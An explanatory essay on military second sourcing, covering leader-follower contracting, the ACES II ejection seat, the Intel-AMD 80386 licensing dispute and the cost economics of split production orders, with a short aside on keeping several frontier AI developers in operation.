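# How Armed Forces Keep Several Suppliers: Second Sourcing, Defence Mergers and the Case of Frontier AI

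## What is a second source, and why do armed forces pay for one?

A second source is a second producer qualified to supply the same military item as the first, or an item that can replace it. Armed forces usually buy a given weapon from one company. In second sourcing, the buyer also pays for another production line, another round of testing and sometimes a whole other design, so that it has an alternative supplier. The United States did this often in the 1970s and 1980s, for missiles, jet engines and warships. *Continuous Competition as an Approach to Maximize Performance* (Wydler, Chang and Schultz, 2012) reports that the practice had since become rare, because fewer suppliers remained and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) had less money to develop second ones. In November 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered a return to second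 sourcing.

A government usually signs a contract for a whole weapon system with a prime contractor, which hires subcontractors for the parts, and they hire subcontractors of their own. Jerry McGinn, a former Pentagon acquisition official, wrote in *Multi-sourcing, MOSA, and producibility form next-level defense acquisition reform* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that neither the Pentagon nor the prime contractors can see far down this chain, so a shortage of a small component can surprise both.

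A firm is the sole source of an item when nobody else is able to supply it. It is a single source when others could, but the buyer has chosen to use only one. (American officials also speak of a "sole-source contract" for any deal they negotiate with one firm without inviting other bids, which muddies things a little.)

To become a second source, a company needs the technical data package for the existing design: the drawings, specifications and process instructions. Its product must also pass qualification, the tests required before the military will buy it for use. The data package is often the harder part. Soderquist (1979), in *Leader/Follower*, an Air Force master's thesis, lists several problems: packages arrive late, design changes make them worthless, firms dispute who owns the contents, and no two factories work in quite the same way. Even a complete package leaves out much of what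 the first firm's staff learned by building the item.

### Why the buyer cannot simply switch

*The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) describes how a typical American weapon programme runs. Two firms, occasionally more, compete for a development contract. The government pays for most of the development, because it can cost tens of billions of dollars and few investors would fund that for a product with one main customer. The winner produces the detailed design, the tooling and the test units. The government then buys the weapon in annual lots for up to 20 years, usually negotiating with the winner alone. Dominy and colleagues call this a franchise.

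So the firms compete once, at the start. Afterwards the loser has no tooling or orders for that weapon, and the buyer comes to depend on the winner as its sole source. The loser may also wait a long time for another chance. The Pentagon awarded no new fighter development contract in the nine years after Boeing lost the F-35 competition to Lockheed Martin in October 2001.

The dependence is worse when the supplier owns the design. McGinn recounted in Breaking Defense that the Pentagon left F-35 upkeep largely to the prime contractor under a contracting model from the 1990s. The Pentagon has since abandoned that model, but the agreements remain in the F-35 contracts, and proprietary technical data restrict what the military can repair or modify itself. This is usually called vendor lock-in, which means depending on a supplier because switching costs too much or takes too long.

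The buyer has some bargaining power because it can order fewer units, or more of a rough substitute, and contractors know it. Even so, Dominy and colleagues concluded that production prices stay above the level a competitive market would reach. The contractor finds ways to cut its costs and keeps the savings for a year or two, until the next negotiations take the lower costs into account. Following the economist William Rogerson, they treated this extra profit as a prize that leads firms to offer good designs, rather than as abuse. This is an argument against second sources, because a second source takes away part of the prize.

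### What the buyer hopes to get

The most obvious aim is secure supply. If two plants already make an item, a strike or hurricane at one need not stop deliveries. Wydler and colleagues compare the second firm to an "insurance policy". That firm is valuable largely because it already knows the programme and can take over quickly. Second sourcing can also protect future supply. A company that leaves a line of military work can be difficult to bring back, so a government may buy from a weaker firm today to have two bidders for the next generation of equipment.

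Officials most often justify competition by saying it lowers prices. If two firms bid for each year's order and the cheaper one gets the larger share, neither can charge whatever it likes. Whether the savings cover the cost of setting up the second firm depends partly on the learning curve, the fall in unit cost as a factory's total output grows. Splitting orders between two firms slows that fall.

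Buyers also hope that a second source will bring better products and more attentive suppliers. In 1984 the US Air Force had General Electric compete with Pratt & Whitney to supply fighter engines, chiefly because it was unhappy with the reliability of Pratt & Whitney's engines. In theory, competition gives each firm a reason to outdo the other, but a firm that expects only part of the production has less to gain from a better design. Dominy and colleagues accept that having two sources may weaken the incentive to innovate.

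Armed forces also pay for a second source to have more production capacity for war. Soderquist recounted that Douglas and Lockheed built B-47 bombers to Boeing's design in the early 1950s because the Korean War and the Cold War required more aircraft sooner. But Dominy and colleagues call capacity "sometimes a need, sometimes a justification", and note that in peacetime the planned quantities of major systems more often go down than up.

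The remaining aim is to insure against a bad design. If a weapon turns out to have a serious fault, a different weapon built for the same job may still work.

An arrangement can serve one of these aims and fail another. Two shipyards, Newport News and Electric Boat, share construction of the US Navy's Virginia-class attack submarine. Both yards stay in business, so the Navy keeps two builders with the skills to do the work. But they divide the work without bidding against each other, so the Navy gains no bargaining power over price. It also gains no protection against a design fault, because both yards build the same boat.

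The U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 links more varied sourcing to innovation, faster production, negotiating leverage and control of costs. A memo issued alongside it sets a "two-to-production" standard, which Inside Government Contracts' *From DAS to WAS* (2025) summarised as requiring at least two qualified sources for critical programme content unless officials waive the requirement. That summary lists less vendor lock-in, more competitive pressure and the ability to increase production quickly as the purposes, but not protection against a flawed design. Accounts differ on how long both suppliers must be kept. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes* interprets the standard as keeping competitors at least up to initial production, which could still leave one producer for the decades of buying that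 follow.

### Four ways to set one up

In a dual award, the government gives contracts to two firms, and each builds its own product to the same requirement. Wydler and colleagues point out that if the government funds both developments in full, this takes more money up front than any other kind of continuing competition. Firms sometimes contribute their own money to win a larger share of production, as General Electric did with its fighter engine. Each firm keeps its own design and does not have to teach its rival anything, but the first firm loses its position as sole supplier and must keep competing for its share of the orders.

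Competitive subcontracting applies second sourcing to subcontractors. The government has the prime contractor qualify two or more suppliers for a part, and often pays for this through the prime's contract. The prime generally provides the drawings. It gives up little and gains some protection against a supplier failing, while the subcontractor that used to be the only supplier loses out. When General Electric developed the gun for the A-10 attack aircraft, the Air Force required it to take on two ammunition makers. Soderquist recorded that the main purpose was to sustain two sources for wartime mobilisation, with price competition secondary. He also classed the programme as leader-follower contracting, so the categories overlap.

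Company-funded second sourcing usually begins when a prime contractor's supplier keeps delivering late or badly. The prime may pay for a replacement out of its own overheads, or persuade a new supplier to buy its own tooling in return for orders. The old supplier loses work in both cases. The government pays nothing directly, though later prices may include some of the cost. If the prime owns the drawings, it can give them to the new supplier. If the old supplier owns them and will not share them, the new supplier has to design and qualify its own part. Because the prime chooses which parts to second-source to protect its own delivery schedule, they may not be the ones a military planner would have chosen.

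In leader-follower contracting, the firm that developed an item (the leader) teaches another firm (the follower) to build it. Under FAR's *Subpart 17.4* (2025), part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation that governs US government purchasing, this is an "extraordinary acquisition technique". Officials may use it only where no other source could meet the need without the leader's help, and the help must stop at what the follower needs in order to produce the item. They can place the contracts in three ways:

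- The leader receives the main contract, subcontracts a set portion of the items to the follower and helps it to make them.
- The leader receives a contract for its help alone, and the follower receives a separate one for production.
- The follower receives the main contract and hires the leader to assist.

Whichever they choose, the contract must contain a firm agreement on the disclosure of trade secrets and proprietary data. According to the law firm Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45*, a September 2025 rewrite of the purchasing rules shortened the provision but did not remove it. It was still in FAR's *Subpart 17.4* (2026), effective from 13 March. The design remains the leader's, except where the government has bought or funded rights to the data. The leader earns a fee for teaching and usually keeps part of the production, but few firms would volunteer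 to train a competitor.

### The ACES II ejection seat

In the 1970s the Air Force wanted one standard ejection seat for its A-10, F-15 and F-16 aircraft. It expected to need 2,500 seats, at about $50,000 each for the first batch, and wanted to keep pressure on the manufacturer. Soderquist's account covers the programme up to September 1979. The programme's managers considered giving the winner's data package to another firm, but they feared late deliveries and higher tooling and production costs, so they chose leader-follower contracting instead.

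They also chose a good time, when two firms were competing with prototypes for the first production contract. The Air Force counted a bidder's willingness to train a follower in its decision. Douglas Aircraft won, and its fiscal year 1977 contract covered 286 seats at a target price of $13.9 million, including $1.5 million to qualify the follower. With the Air Force's consent, Douglas selected Weber Aircraft as the follower and helped it build four seats. Those seats went through Douglas's quality checks and then the Air Force's sled tests. Qualification took 18 months.

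Douglas had good reason to delay. It could not easily use data rights as an excuse, because the Air Force had sponsored the seat's development and so held considerable rights to the data. The Air Force also tied Douglas's progress payments, the instalments that finance a contractor while it works, to a schedule of leader-follower milestones. Managers had considered bonuses and penalties, but bonuses would have reduced the savings and penalties might have led to the termination of the contract.

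Qualifying Weber, testing its seats and paying for its tooling and early learning (about $3.5 million for the last two) would add 5.5 per cent to the cost of the programme. Competition had to cut costs by that much to break even, and the managers hoped it would cut them by 25 to 30 per cent. But the calculation depended on the size of the orders, and by 1979 budget cuts had already lowered the required production rate to a level one firm could meet. Douglas had contracts for 1,950 seats, and Weber had built four seats.

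The rest of this account comes from The Ejection Site, an enthusiasts' website. Both firms bid for each contract from 1982 to 1990. The site says this competition kept the unit cost low, but it gives no prices to support this. In 1990, with fewer seats to buy, the Air Force gave all the work to McDonnell Douglas, Douglas's parent company. Weber soon stopped making ejection seats. It had made about 1,500 of the roughly 8,000 seats produced by May 1997.

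The Air Force got eight years of bidding, and probably lower prices, but no lasting second source. In 2019 it gave Collins Aerospace a sole-source deal for a new seat, reasoning that no other company could effectively offer one. After long delays, it started asking companies about alternatives, which an observer quoted by Breaking Defense called a "time-honored tactic" for putting pressure on an incumbent.

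### Copies and independent designs

Weber's seats were identical to Douglas's because the Air Force wanted a standard seat. In a licensed copy like this, the second source builds the first firm's design from the first firm's documents. A second source can instead develop an independent design that meets the same requirement. Dominy and colleagues use the trade terms "build-to-print" for the first approach and "form, fit, and function" for the second, and give an engine as an example of each. Pratt & Whitney built General Electric's F404 for the F/A-18 from General Electric's data, while General Electric offered its own engine for the F-16.

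When the second supplier copies the first supplier's design, the military needs only one stock of spares and one set of repair manuals, and nobody pays to develop the item twice. The FAR lists uniformity and interchangeable parts among the objectives of leader-follower contracting. A copy protects the buyer against a fire at the first factory and can lower the price, but it does not protect against a mistake in the drawings, because both factories work from them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate systems fail for one shared reason. An independent design costs more and complicates maintenance. It may avoid the fault, although two teams can still make the same mistake separately.

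The distinction also applies to frontier AI developers, the companies and other bodies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Should states act to keep several of them operating, and for which of these aims? A government that fears losing access to its supplier needs another developer whose model is good enough and ready to use, and a licensed copy of the first model might be enough. A government that fears one flawed model will fail everywhere at once needs developers whose models do not share the flaw, so a copy would not help.

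## Why did chip makers license their designs to rivals, and why did they stop?

A missile or computer built around a particular chip needs that chip for as long as it stays in production. If the chip's only maker has factory trouble or leaves the business, the buyer has to wait or redesign the product. From the industry's early years until the mid-1980s, American chip makers reduced this risk by licensing their designs to competitors. The US military insisted on such licensing when it was the main customer, and commercial customers such as IBM later asked for it too. Intel broke with the practice in 1985, when it released its 80386 processor and did not license the design to competitors.

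### The military's requirement

The integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon, went on sale in 1961. The military worried that production problems or a supplier leaving the market would delay any system that relied on a particular circuit. According to *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011), the military therefore required its suppliers to develop a second source, another American producer able to make an "electronically and functionally identical" product.

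Firms exchanged chip designs and shared enough process knowledge for the copy to match the original. Drawings alone were not enough for this, as Soderquist also found in aircraft work.

The requirement also made it less risky to buy from a young company. Western European defence ministries mostly gave their contracts to established suppliers, while the US military bought from firms with little or no record of supplying it. In 1959, new firms made 63 per cent of all semiconductor sales and 69 per cent of sales to the military, according to figures from Mowery and the economist Richard Nelson quoted in Ran's *Defense Procurement Funding to Business Enterprises in the Development of U.S. Electronics* (2007). They received only 22 per cent of federal research contracts, so the military helped them more as a customer than as a funder of research.

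Mowery argues that easy entry and the quick spread of knowledge led American firms to try a wider range of technical approaches, and that hard competition then eliminated the worse ones. But the second-source requirement was only one of several causes. The 1959 figures predate the sale of integrated circuits. AT&T, whose laboratory invented the transistor, had been teaching other firms to make transistors since the early 1950s. In 1956, to settle a government antitrust case, it agreed to license its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates. Nobody has separated the effect of second sourcing from that of the settlement, and it may not be possible.

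Employ America, a think tank that favours industrial policy, argues that duplicating equipment and training in this way sped up innovation, because a process that worked in one firm soon spread to the others. It adds that the military could afford the duplication because it cared much less about price than commercial customers did.

### How the government lost its leverage

Commercial demand for integrated circuits soon overtook military demand. Mowery reports total American sales and the government's share for five years, and multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of government purchases.

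| Year | US sales of integrated circuits ($ million) | Government share (%) | Government purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100 | 4 |
| 1965 | 79 | 55 | 43 |
| 1969 | 413 | 36 | 149 |
| 1974 | 1,204 | 20 | 241 |
| 1978 | 2,080 | 10 | 208 |

The government was buying about fifty times as much in 1978 as in 1962, yet it had far less power over its suppliers. In 1962 a chip maker that refused the military's terms had nobody else to sell to. By 1978 it would have been giving up a tenth of the market, and a demanding tenth at that, since military buyers wanted parts that could survive heat and vibration and took a long time to order them. (A state that wants to set terms for AI developers has to ask how large a customer it is, too.)

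The Pentagon had little influence left when it tried to steer the industry again. By the 1970s the chips in military equipment often lagged behind commercial ones, so in 1980 it started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme to close the gap. It planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years, but the programme ran for ten, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives. Mowery takes this as evidence of the government's limited influence in a commercial market. It is only indirect evidence about second sourcing, because the programme paid for research rather than for second sources.

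### What IBM and other commercial buyers wanted

Second sourcing continued after the military ceased to be the dominant buyer because commercial buyers wanted it too. The Supreme Court of California noted in a footnote to *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (1994) that computer manufacturers often preferred a chip to have more than one source, because this helped ensure competition and a reliable supply. In Mowery's account, the military worried about delays and suppliers leaving the business. Commercial buyers shared that worry, but they also wanted two firms bidding for their orders.

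IBM chose the 8088, a version of Intel's 8086 processor, for its first personal computer, which Intel dates to 12 August 1981. Intel had already licensed Fujitsu and Siemens. According to the computing-history newsletter Abort Retry Fail, IBM wanted an American licensee as well, so Intel signed an agreement with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), another Californian chip maker. IBM's demand was similar to the military's but had no procurement rule behind it. Intel agreed because it wanted the order and IBM could take its business elsewhere.

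According to the court, Intel also hoped to make the 8086's basic architecture the market standard, which would guarantee sales of later chips. It needed another producer to help, so it approached AMD.

### The 1982 agreement

AMD would have to give up its plan to enter the market with another chip maker, Zilog. It also felt that Intel had treated it badly under an earlier second-source deal. So it wanted a long arrangement that would cover the 8086 and its later generations.

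The two firms signed a ten-year agreement in February 1982, which either could cancel after five years with a year's notice. Each could offer its products to the other. If the other firm accepted a product, it received the technical information and licences to make it and paid a royalty. In return, the developer earned the right to become a second source for one of the other firm's products. A formula based on the complexity and size of the chips set the rate of exchange, so a firm could not swap a trivial part for a major processor.

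In such a transfer, the first firm might give the second a magnetic tape containing the chip's detailed design. The second firm would use the tape to produce the masks, the patterns from which a factory makes the circuit (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Following "ICE" Module of Trial*, 1994). This was much quicker than reverse engineering, in which a firm takes apart a finished chip and works out how to build one that does the same job.

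At first, AMD could buy the rights to the 8086 and some other products for cash. From 1986 it could make anything in Intel's range if Intel had by then taken enough of AMD's own products. A 1984 amendment gave AMD the next two processors, the 80186 and 80286, for substantial royalties. Intel also agreed to accept several products that AMD was still developing, in some cases only if the final specifications were satisfactory. The arbitrator later found that if Intel took even some of them, AMD would have Intel's range without restriction or royalties.

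The weakness of this arrangement was that AMD could earn rights to the next processor only if Intel accepted AMD's products, which Intel did not have to do. AMD thought it had joined a partnership, while Intel thought the agreement was "little more than an armed truce", with each exchange open to fresh bargaining. The arbitrator rejected both views. He held that neither firm had to act substantially against its own interests, but each had to negotiate in good faith or end the agreement.

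### Intel's concealed decision

In mid-1984 Intel decided to be the sole source of the 80386, its first 32-bit processor in the 8086 line, and to keep that decision secret. It would take no more products from AMD, so AMD could not earn the rights to the chip. An internal memo from October 1984 advised managers to assure AMD that it was Intel's primary source and, in the next line, to "take no more AMD products under the current agreement".

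Intel had two reasons for secrecy. It feared that AMD might go to a competitor, and a 1986 memo that named Hitachi and NEC said Intel should do nothing to encourage this. It also feared that customers might be put off. *AMD Awarded 386 Rights, $15 Million Damages* (Slater, 1992) quotes an internal Intel document warning that openly being the sole source "would limit the 386 market". Dave House, the Intel vice-president in charge of microprocessors, wrote in his notes that Intel did not need a second source, "especially since everyone assumes AMD will be one". Slater concluded that Intel had set out to deceive its customers as well as AMD.

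AMD had offered Intel a graphics chip, the Quad Pixel Display Manager. Intel had promised to accept it if the two firms could agree on the specifications, but the arbitrator found that Intel rejected it without trying to settle the remaining differences. Electronic Design's *A Conversation With Judge J. Barton Phelps* reports that either this chip or a hard-disk controller that Intel also rejected would have earned AMD enough points for the 80386.

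Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, gave a different account after the award. He said that Intel had tried to make the agreement work in 1985 and 1986, that AMD had failed to deliver, and that the memos reflected the frustration this caused. The arbitrator also thought poorly of AMD's performance, which gives Grove's account some support. But his account does not explain the memo of October 1984, which was written before the period he described.

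### The arbitration and the award

In April 1987, AMD asked a court to order arbitration, and Intel gave notice that it was ending the agreement. Barton Phelps, a retired judge, arbitrated the case, which took four and a half years and 355 days of hearings.

Phelps ruled in 1990 that AMD was not entitled to the 80386 design, because it had not produced anything that Intel was obliged to accept. He also found that Intel had acted in bad faith by hiding its decision, and that AMD had kept believing for about two years that the agreement had a future. But he thought AMD should have guessed the truth by mid-1985 and either sought arbitration then or started reverse engineering the chip when it became available in July 1986. He accepted AMD's figure of $268 million for its lost profits on the 80386 but refused to award it, blaming AMD's "inertia".

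Phelps made his final award in early 1992. AMD had asked for $2.2 billion. According to Slater, it was awarded $15 million in damages, all for breaches involving chips other than the 80386. For Intel's bad faith, Phelps awarded AMD one dollar and a permanent, royalty-free licence to any Intel intellectual property in the version of the 80386 that AMD had by then developed. Intel was suing AMD over that chip, and the licence was meant to give AMD a complete defence.

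Intel argued that an arbitrator had no power to grant such a licence. A trial court confirmed the award, but an appeals court struck out the licence in June 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Revokes AMD Rights to 386 Technology* (1993) called the reversal unexpected. The Supreme Court of California restored the licence on 30 December 1994, by four votes to three. The majority held that a remedy is valid if it is rationally related to the contract and the breach. The dissenters objected that an arbitrator should not have been able to award AMD rights it could never have earned under the contract.

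California courts may not re-examine the evidence behind an arbitrator's findings, so the judges took Phelps's account as correct, and their ruling does not independently confirm that Intel acted in bad faith. The delay matters more to a buyer. AMD's right to sell its 80386 became secure ten years after Intel had decided to withhold the design, and by then AMD was already selling copies of the next processor, the 80486.

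### Why a monopolist would invite a rival

House had never seen the point of second sourcing. In the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Marketing Oral History Panel* (2008), he recalled that Intel would spend about 15 per cent of its revenue on research and development, win the market with a better product and then give that product to a competitor. Two papers from the late 1980s explain why a firm might do this voluntarily.

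Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, consider a customer that has to spend money before it can use a product. Once the customer has spent that money, the seller can raise the price. A customer that expects this may never buy, so the seller also loses.

In an invented example, a computer maker needs one batch of chips this year and another next year. Each batch is worth $100 million to the computer maker and costs the chip maker $20 million to produce. The computer maker must first spend $120 million on software and circuit boards that work with no other chip. The two batches are worth $200 million and the total cost is $160 million, which leaves $40 million for the two firms to share.

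With a single supplier, the project fails. By the second year the computer maker has spent its $120 million, so the supplier can charge the full $100 million that the second batch is worth. The computer maker foresees this and expects to gain nothing in the second year. In the first year it would spend $120 million to use chips worth $100 million, so it would turn down the first batch even if it were free. The supplier could offer it $20 million to take the chips, but a customer might then keep the money and not use them.

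If the supplier licenses a rival before it sells anything, the two firms undercut each other in the second year until the price is close to the $20 million cost, and the computer maker gains $80 million. The computer maker is therefore willing to pay up to $60 million for the first batch. The supplier makes $40 million on that batch and nothing on the second, so its total profit is $40 million higher than it would have been without the licence.

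The supplier can charge its rival a royalty, as long as the licence fixes the amount in advance. With a royalty of $30 million a batch, the second-year price settles at about $50 million. The computer maker will pay only $30 million for the first batch. But the supplier earns $30 million on the second batch whoever makes it, so its total profit is still $40 million.

A supplier does not need to license a rival if the customer's setup costs are small. If they were $60 million, a lone supplier could sell the first batch for $40 million and the second for $100 million, for a total profit of $100 million. With a rival, it could charge up to $120 million for the first batch but would make no profit on the second, so its total profit would be the same. Farrell and Gallini show that committing to a rival raises the seller's profits when setup costs are large, but that the seller can typically do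 as well without one when they are small. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, describe introductory discounts like the lone supplier's as a way firms compete for customers who will later find it hard to leave.

A long-term contract could also hold down the later price, but quality is harder to write into a contract. *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (Shepard, 1987) assumes that sellers can make binding promises about price but not about quality. Suppose a contract sets the second-year price at $50 million. A lone supplier might save $10 million by skimping on testing and delivery, leaving the buyer with a batch worth only $50 million. The buyer again gains nothing and has no reason to adopt the chip. If two firms sell the chip, the one that skimps loses the order. Shepard finds that licensing can therefore be profitable even when it raises the industry's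 costs. In the example, it would be worth spending an extra $15 million on a second factory, since the alternative is no sale.

### Does the 80386 fit the theory?

The 8086 fits this explanation well. Intel was competing with several other architectures, and customers who chose the 8086 had to spend a lot up front. George Alexy, who managed the marketing of Intel's processors, told the Computer History Museum's panel that customers wrote most of their software in assembly language or in a language that Intel supplied, and that moving it to another architecture was difficult and expensive. Intel was willing to create a competitor to get customers to take on these setup costs.

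By 1985 many customers had already spent money on software for Intel's earlier chips. Six companies were selling 32-bit processors when the 80386 came out, but only Intel's would run that software. Alexy described Intel's aim as keeping "that lock on our customers". The theory implies that a seller in this position no longer needs to promise its existing customers anything, and Intel did stop sharing its designs at about this time.

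House instead said that Intel now made the chip in more than one of its own factories, so an earthquake or fire at one would not cut off supply, and that demand was strong enough for customers to accept a single supplier. The Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor sole source decision oral history panel* (2008) adds that manufacturing had become more reliable and that Intel had a method, "copy exactly", for running duplicate factories. All this probably mattered, but a second source protects buyers against both interruptions and price increases, while Intel's additional factories protected them only against interruptions.

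The memos fit the theory less well. If every customer had already been committed, Intel would have had no reason to hide its decision. Its managers evidently thought that some buyers of the 80386 still wanted a second source, and they tried to get the benefit of promising one without keeping the promise. In the example, this would be like announcing a rival to collect the $60 million first-year price, then charging $100 million in the second year because the rival never appeared. It is hard to say whether being open would have cost Intel many sales, since the company never tried it.

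In Farrell and Gallini's model, the seller cannot go back on its commitment, but Intel could. Under the 1982 agreement, AMD had to earn the rights to each new design, and Intel could refuse what AMD offered in exchange. Customers were committing their software to a whole family of processors, but AMD had rights to only some of those processors. A buyer who chose the 8086 in 1982 partly because it had two makers would have found, when the 80386 arrived, that the software was still as hard to move but there was no longer a second maker. House said that after the 80386, companies generally stopped second-sourcing their successful products.

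### AMD's own chips

AMD reverse engineered the 80386 and began producing its own version, the Am386, in March 1991, nearly five years after it could have started work. American law allows a firm to study a competitor's chip and produce an original layout that performs the same function.

This gave AMD's buyers a different chip that ran the same software, instead of a licensed copy that arrived when Intel chose to hand over a tape. AMD could try to make its chip faster and did not need Intel's help to manufacture it. Slater thought the Am386 was as good as Intel's chip and in some respects better, and doubted that AMD would have used Intel's design by then even if someone had given it one.

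AMD still depended on Intel's microcode, the built-in program that controls a processor's internal operations. When AMD reverse engineered the 80486, it copied this code bit for bit, so it would have copied any mistakes too. AMD had a licence for most of the code, but in October 1994 the federal court ruled that the licence did not cover about 250 lines that engineers used for debugging. The court also found that AMD could have built a compatible chip without those lines.

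Patents were a further obstacle for newcomers. Chips and Technologies, the second company to announce processors compatible with the 80386, used none of Intel's microcode, but Intel sued it for patent infringement in February 1992, within days of the arbitration award. Slater noted that AMD did not face that problem because it already had a patent cross-licence with Intel. The two firms had signed it in 1976 and extended it to 1995 as part of the 1982 agreement.

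## When does splitting an order between two producers save money?

A split buy, in which two producers divide an order and usually bid each year for the larger share, saves money only if competition lowers prices by more than the added costs of using two producers. A government that wants a second maker for a missile usually has to pay to set one up, whereas computer makers gained a second supplier of the 80386 without that expense because AMD paid for its own version. Dividing the order also means that each producer builds fewer units, so costs fall more slowly along the learning curve. Researchers have argued for sixty years about how often split buys save money. They can't work this out from the accounts, because nobody knows what a single producer would have charged.

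### What it costs to learn twice

Under the usual learning-curve formula, the nth unit costs a·n^(−b), where a is the cost of the first unit and b determines how quickly costs fall. On an 85 per cent curve, b is about 0.234 and each doubling of output lowers the unit cost by 15 per cent. If the first missile costs $1 million, the second costs $850,000, the fourth $722,500 and the thousandth about $198,000.

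One producer building 1,000 missiles would spend about $258 million. Two producers building 500 each would spend about $303 million in total, so competition has to cut prices by about 15 per cent before the buyer breaks even. On a 90 per cent curve, splitting the order loses less learning, so a 10 per cent cut is enough. The last column of the table adds an invented $20 million for setting up and testing the second firm.

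| Learning curve | One producer ($ million) | Two equal producers ($ million) | Break-even price cut | Break-even cut with $20 million set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 per cent | 258 | 303 | 15 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 412 | 458 | 10 per cent | 14 per cent |

Before set-up costs, the cut needed for an even split to break even is roughly the fall in cost at each doubling of output, because each firm finishes one doubling short of where a single firm would have. An uneven split lowers the required cut only slightly. On the 85 per cent curve, it falls from about 15 per cent to about 14 per cent if one firm builds 700 missiles and the other 300.

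These figures are based on the assumptions that prices follow costs, the two firms are equally good, each starts from scratch, and unit cost does not depend on how many missiles a factory builds in a year. They also exclude interest.

In practice a second firm seldom starts from scratch. Johnstone (2023), in *Second Source Manufacturing*, gives an example in which the first firm needs 20,000 hours for its first unit and, on an 80 per cent learning curve, just under 4,000 for its 150th. A second firm then joins and picks up 80 per cent of what the first has learned. Its first unit takes 7,188 hours, about what the first firm needed for its 24th. After each has built another 350 units, the second firm is still about 10 per cent slower. But if it avoids the first firm's early problems with late drawings and faulty tools, and learns faster, on a 76 per cent curve, it ends up quicker than the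 first firm. Johnstone concludes that an estimator cannot tell from theory which outcome to expect.

Splitting an order also raises unit cost because each factory produces less per year. Birkler and Large, in *Dual-Source Procurement in the Tomahawk Program*, mention an industry rule of thumb that unit cost falls by 15 per cent when a factory doubles its annual output. By that rule, halving each factory's output would add to the cost of lost learning and raise the break-even cut on the 85 per cent learning curve from 15 to about 28 per cent. They doubt that the rule fits every firm equally well, so the higher figure is only a rough guide.

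### How a firm can profit by losing

In a typical yearly competition, the government asks each firm to price a range of quantities, perhaps from 20 to 80 per cent of the order in steps of ten. The firm with the higher price still gets at least its minimum sustaining rate, the lowest output at which a production line can keep its workforce and suppliers. Without that guarantee, the government might have only one bidder the next year, but the guarantee also means that a firm can do well even if it loses the competition.

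Suppose two firms bid on an order for 100 missiles, which would cost either firm $1 million each to build. The winner makes 60 and the loser makes 40. A firm that wins with a bid of $1.1 million per missile earns a profit of $6 million. If it bids $1.3 million and loses, it earns $12 million. *Competition in Defense Acquisition* (Boger, Greer and Liao, 1989) calls such a firm a "happy loser".

The two firms can also keep prices high without speaking to each other, which economists call tacit collusion. If both bid $1.3 million per missile and share the order equally, each earns $15 million. A firm that undercuts the other by $10,000 wins 60 missiles and earns $17.4 million, but its rival will probably cut its price next year. If the winner took all 100 missiles, undercutting would earn $29 million and be much more tempting.

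Boger and colleagues obtained one contractor's bids for a major weapon, with the names and figures disguised. The contractor's price for the smallest share of the order was far above what its costs would justify. Its unit price also rose at 70 and 80 per cent of the order, although larger quantities should be cheaper to build, presumably because it did not expect its rival to compete for so much. Its second-year bids were higher than its first-year bids, even after adjustment for inflation. This was one firm in one programme, so it proves only that such overpricing can occur. Gansler, Lucyshyn and Vorhis, who favour split buys, say in *Impact of Continuous Competition on Operations and Support Costs* (2011) that there is no evidence of collusion in defence purchasing, but a firm can raise its bids in this way without colluding. Overpricing is also harder to catch when the government buys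 by competition, because it then gives up much of its right to inspect a contractor's costs.

*A Review of the Literature* (Washington, 1997) summarises work by the economists James Anton and Dennis Yao on when splitting an order helps the buyer. They found that it depends on whether the firms know each other's costs. If they do, the buyer pays less by giving the whole order to one winner. In a split, each firm can work out how much to ask for its part before the buyer would prefer a single supplier, and either can spoil the split by asking too much, so neither has to bid low. If the firms are unsure of each other's costs, they find it harder to coordinate in this way, and a split can leave both the buyer and the bidders better off.

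Buyers can discourage high bids in several ways. Dominy and colleagues, whose study for the Pentagon described the weapon "franchise", recommend splitting the order less evenly, such as 65/35 instead of 55/45, and credibly threatening to give a firm nothing that year if its bid is outrageous. They also suggest ending the programme with a winner-take-all contract for the remaining units. For some parts of its Trident missile, the Navy bought equal quantities from both firms, which avoided yearly swings in factory output, but paid the cheaper firm a profit rate about 10 per cent higher.

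Whether splitting an order saves money depends a good deal on how the competition is designed. CSBA's *The Effects of Competition on Defense Acquisitions*, which uses game theory to model contractors' bids, finds that some combinations of rounds, quantities and shares lead firms to bid higher than they otherwise would. Alcalde and Dahm, in a working paper from the Nottingham School of Economics, propose an auction in which the bids themselves determine the shares. It can cost even less than buying from one firm, but only if the bidders who get nothing are competitive too, and a government with only two suppliers left has no such bidders.

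### The effect on the original designer

Splitting production also gives firms less reason to invest in a good design, because the winner earns less from production. Suppose a firm could spend $25 million of its own money on a better design, which would raise its chance of winning a development contest from 50 to 80 per cent. If the winner can expect $100 million in production profits, the extra 30 percentage points are worth $30 million, so the firm spends the money. If the government plans to give half the production to a second source, the expected profits fall to $50 million and the improvement is worth only $15 million, so the firm doesn't invest.

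The economists Michael Riordan and David Sappington analysed this effect of a planned second source in 1989. The savings studies almost never include it because they compare prices for a design that already exists.

### The 25 per cent claim and the 1984 Act

In 1965 the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told a congressional committee about evidence that competition saved 25 per cent or more on items the military had previously bought from one firm. Boger and colleagues found that policymakers were still repeating that figure more than twenty years later. Many studies seemed to support it. Gansler and colleagues list 13 estimates from 1964 to 1979, ranging from 12 to 52 per cent, and describe them as net savings.

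That description is too generous because, according to Washington, at least four of the studies on the list left out the cost of running the competition or setting up the second firm. In two of the studies, 48 of the 55 items were not major systems and cost only $4,100 to $8,400 each. A second maker of a simple electronic part needs little new tooling, so savings on such parts are weak evidence that splitting orders for missiles or ships would save money.

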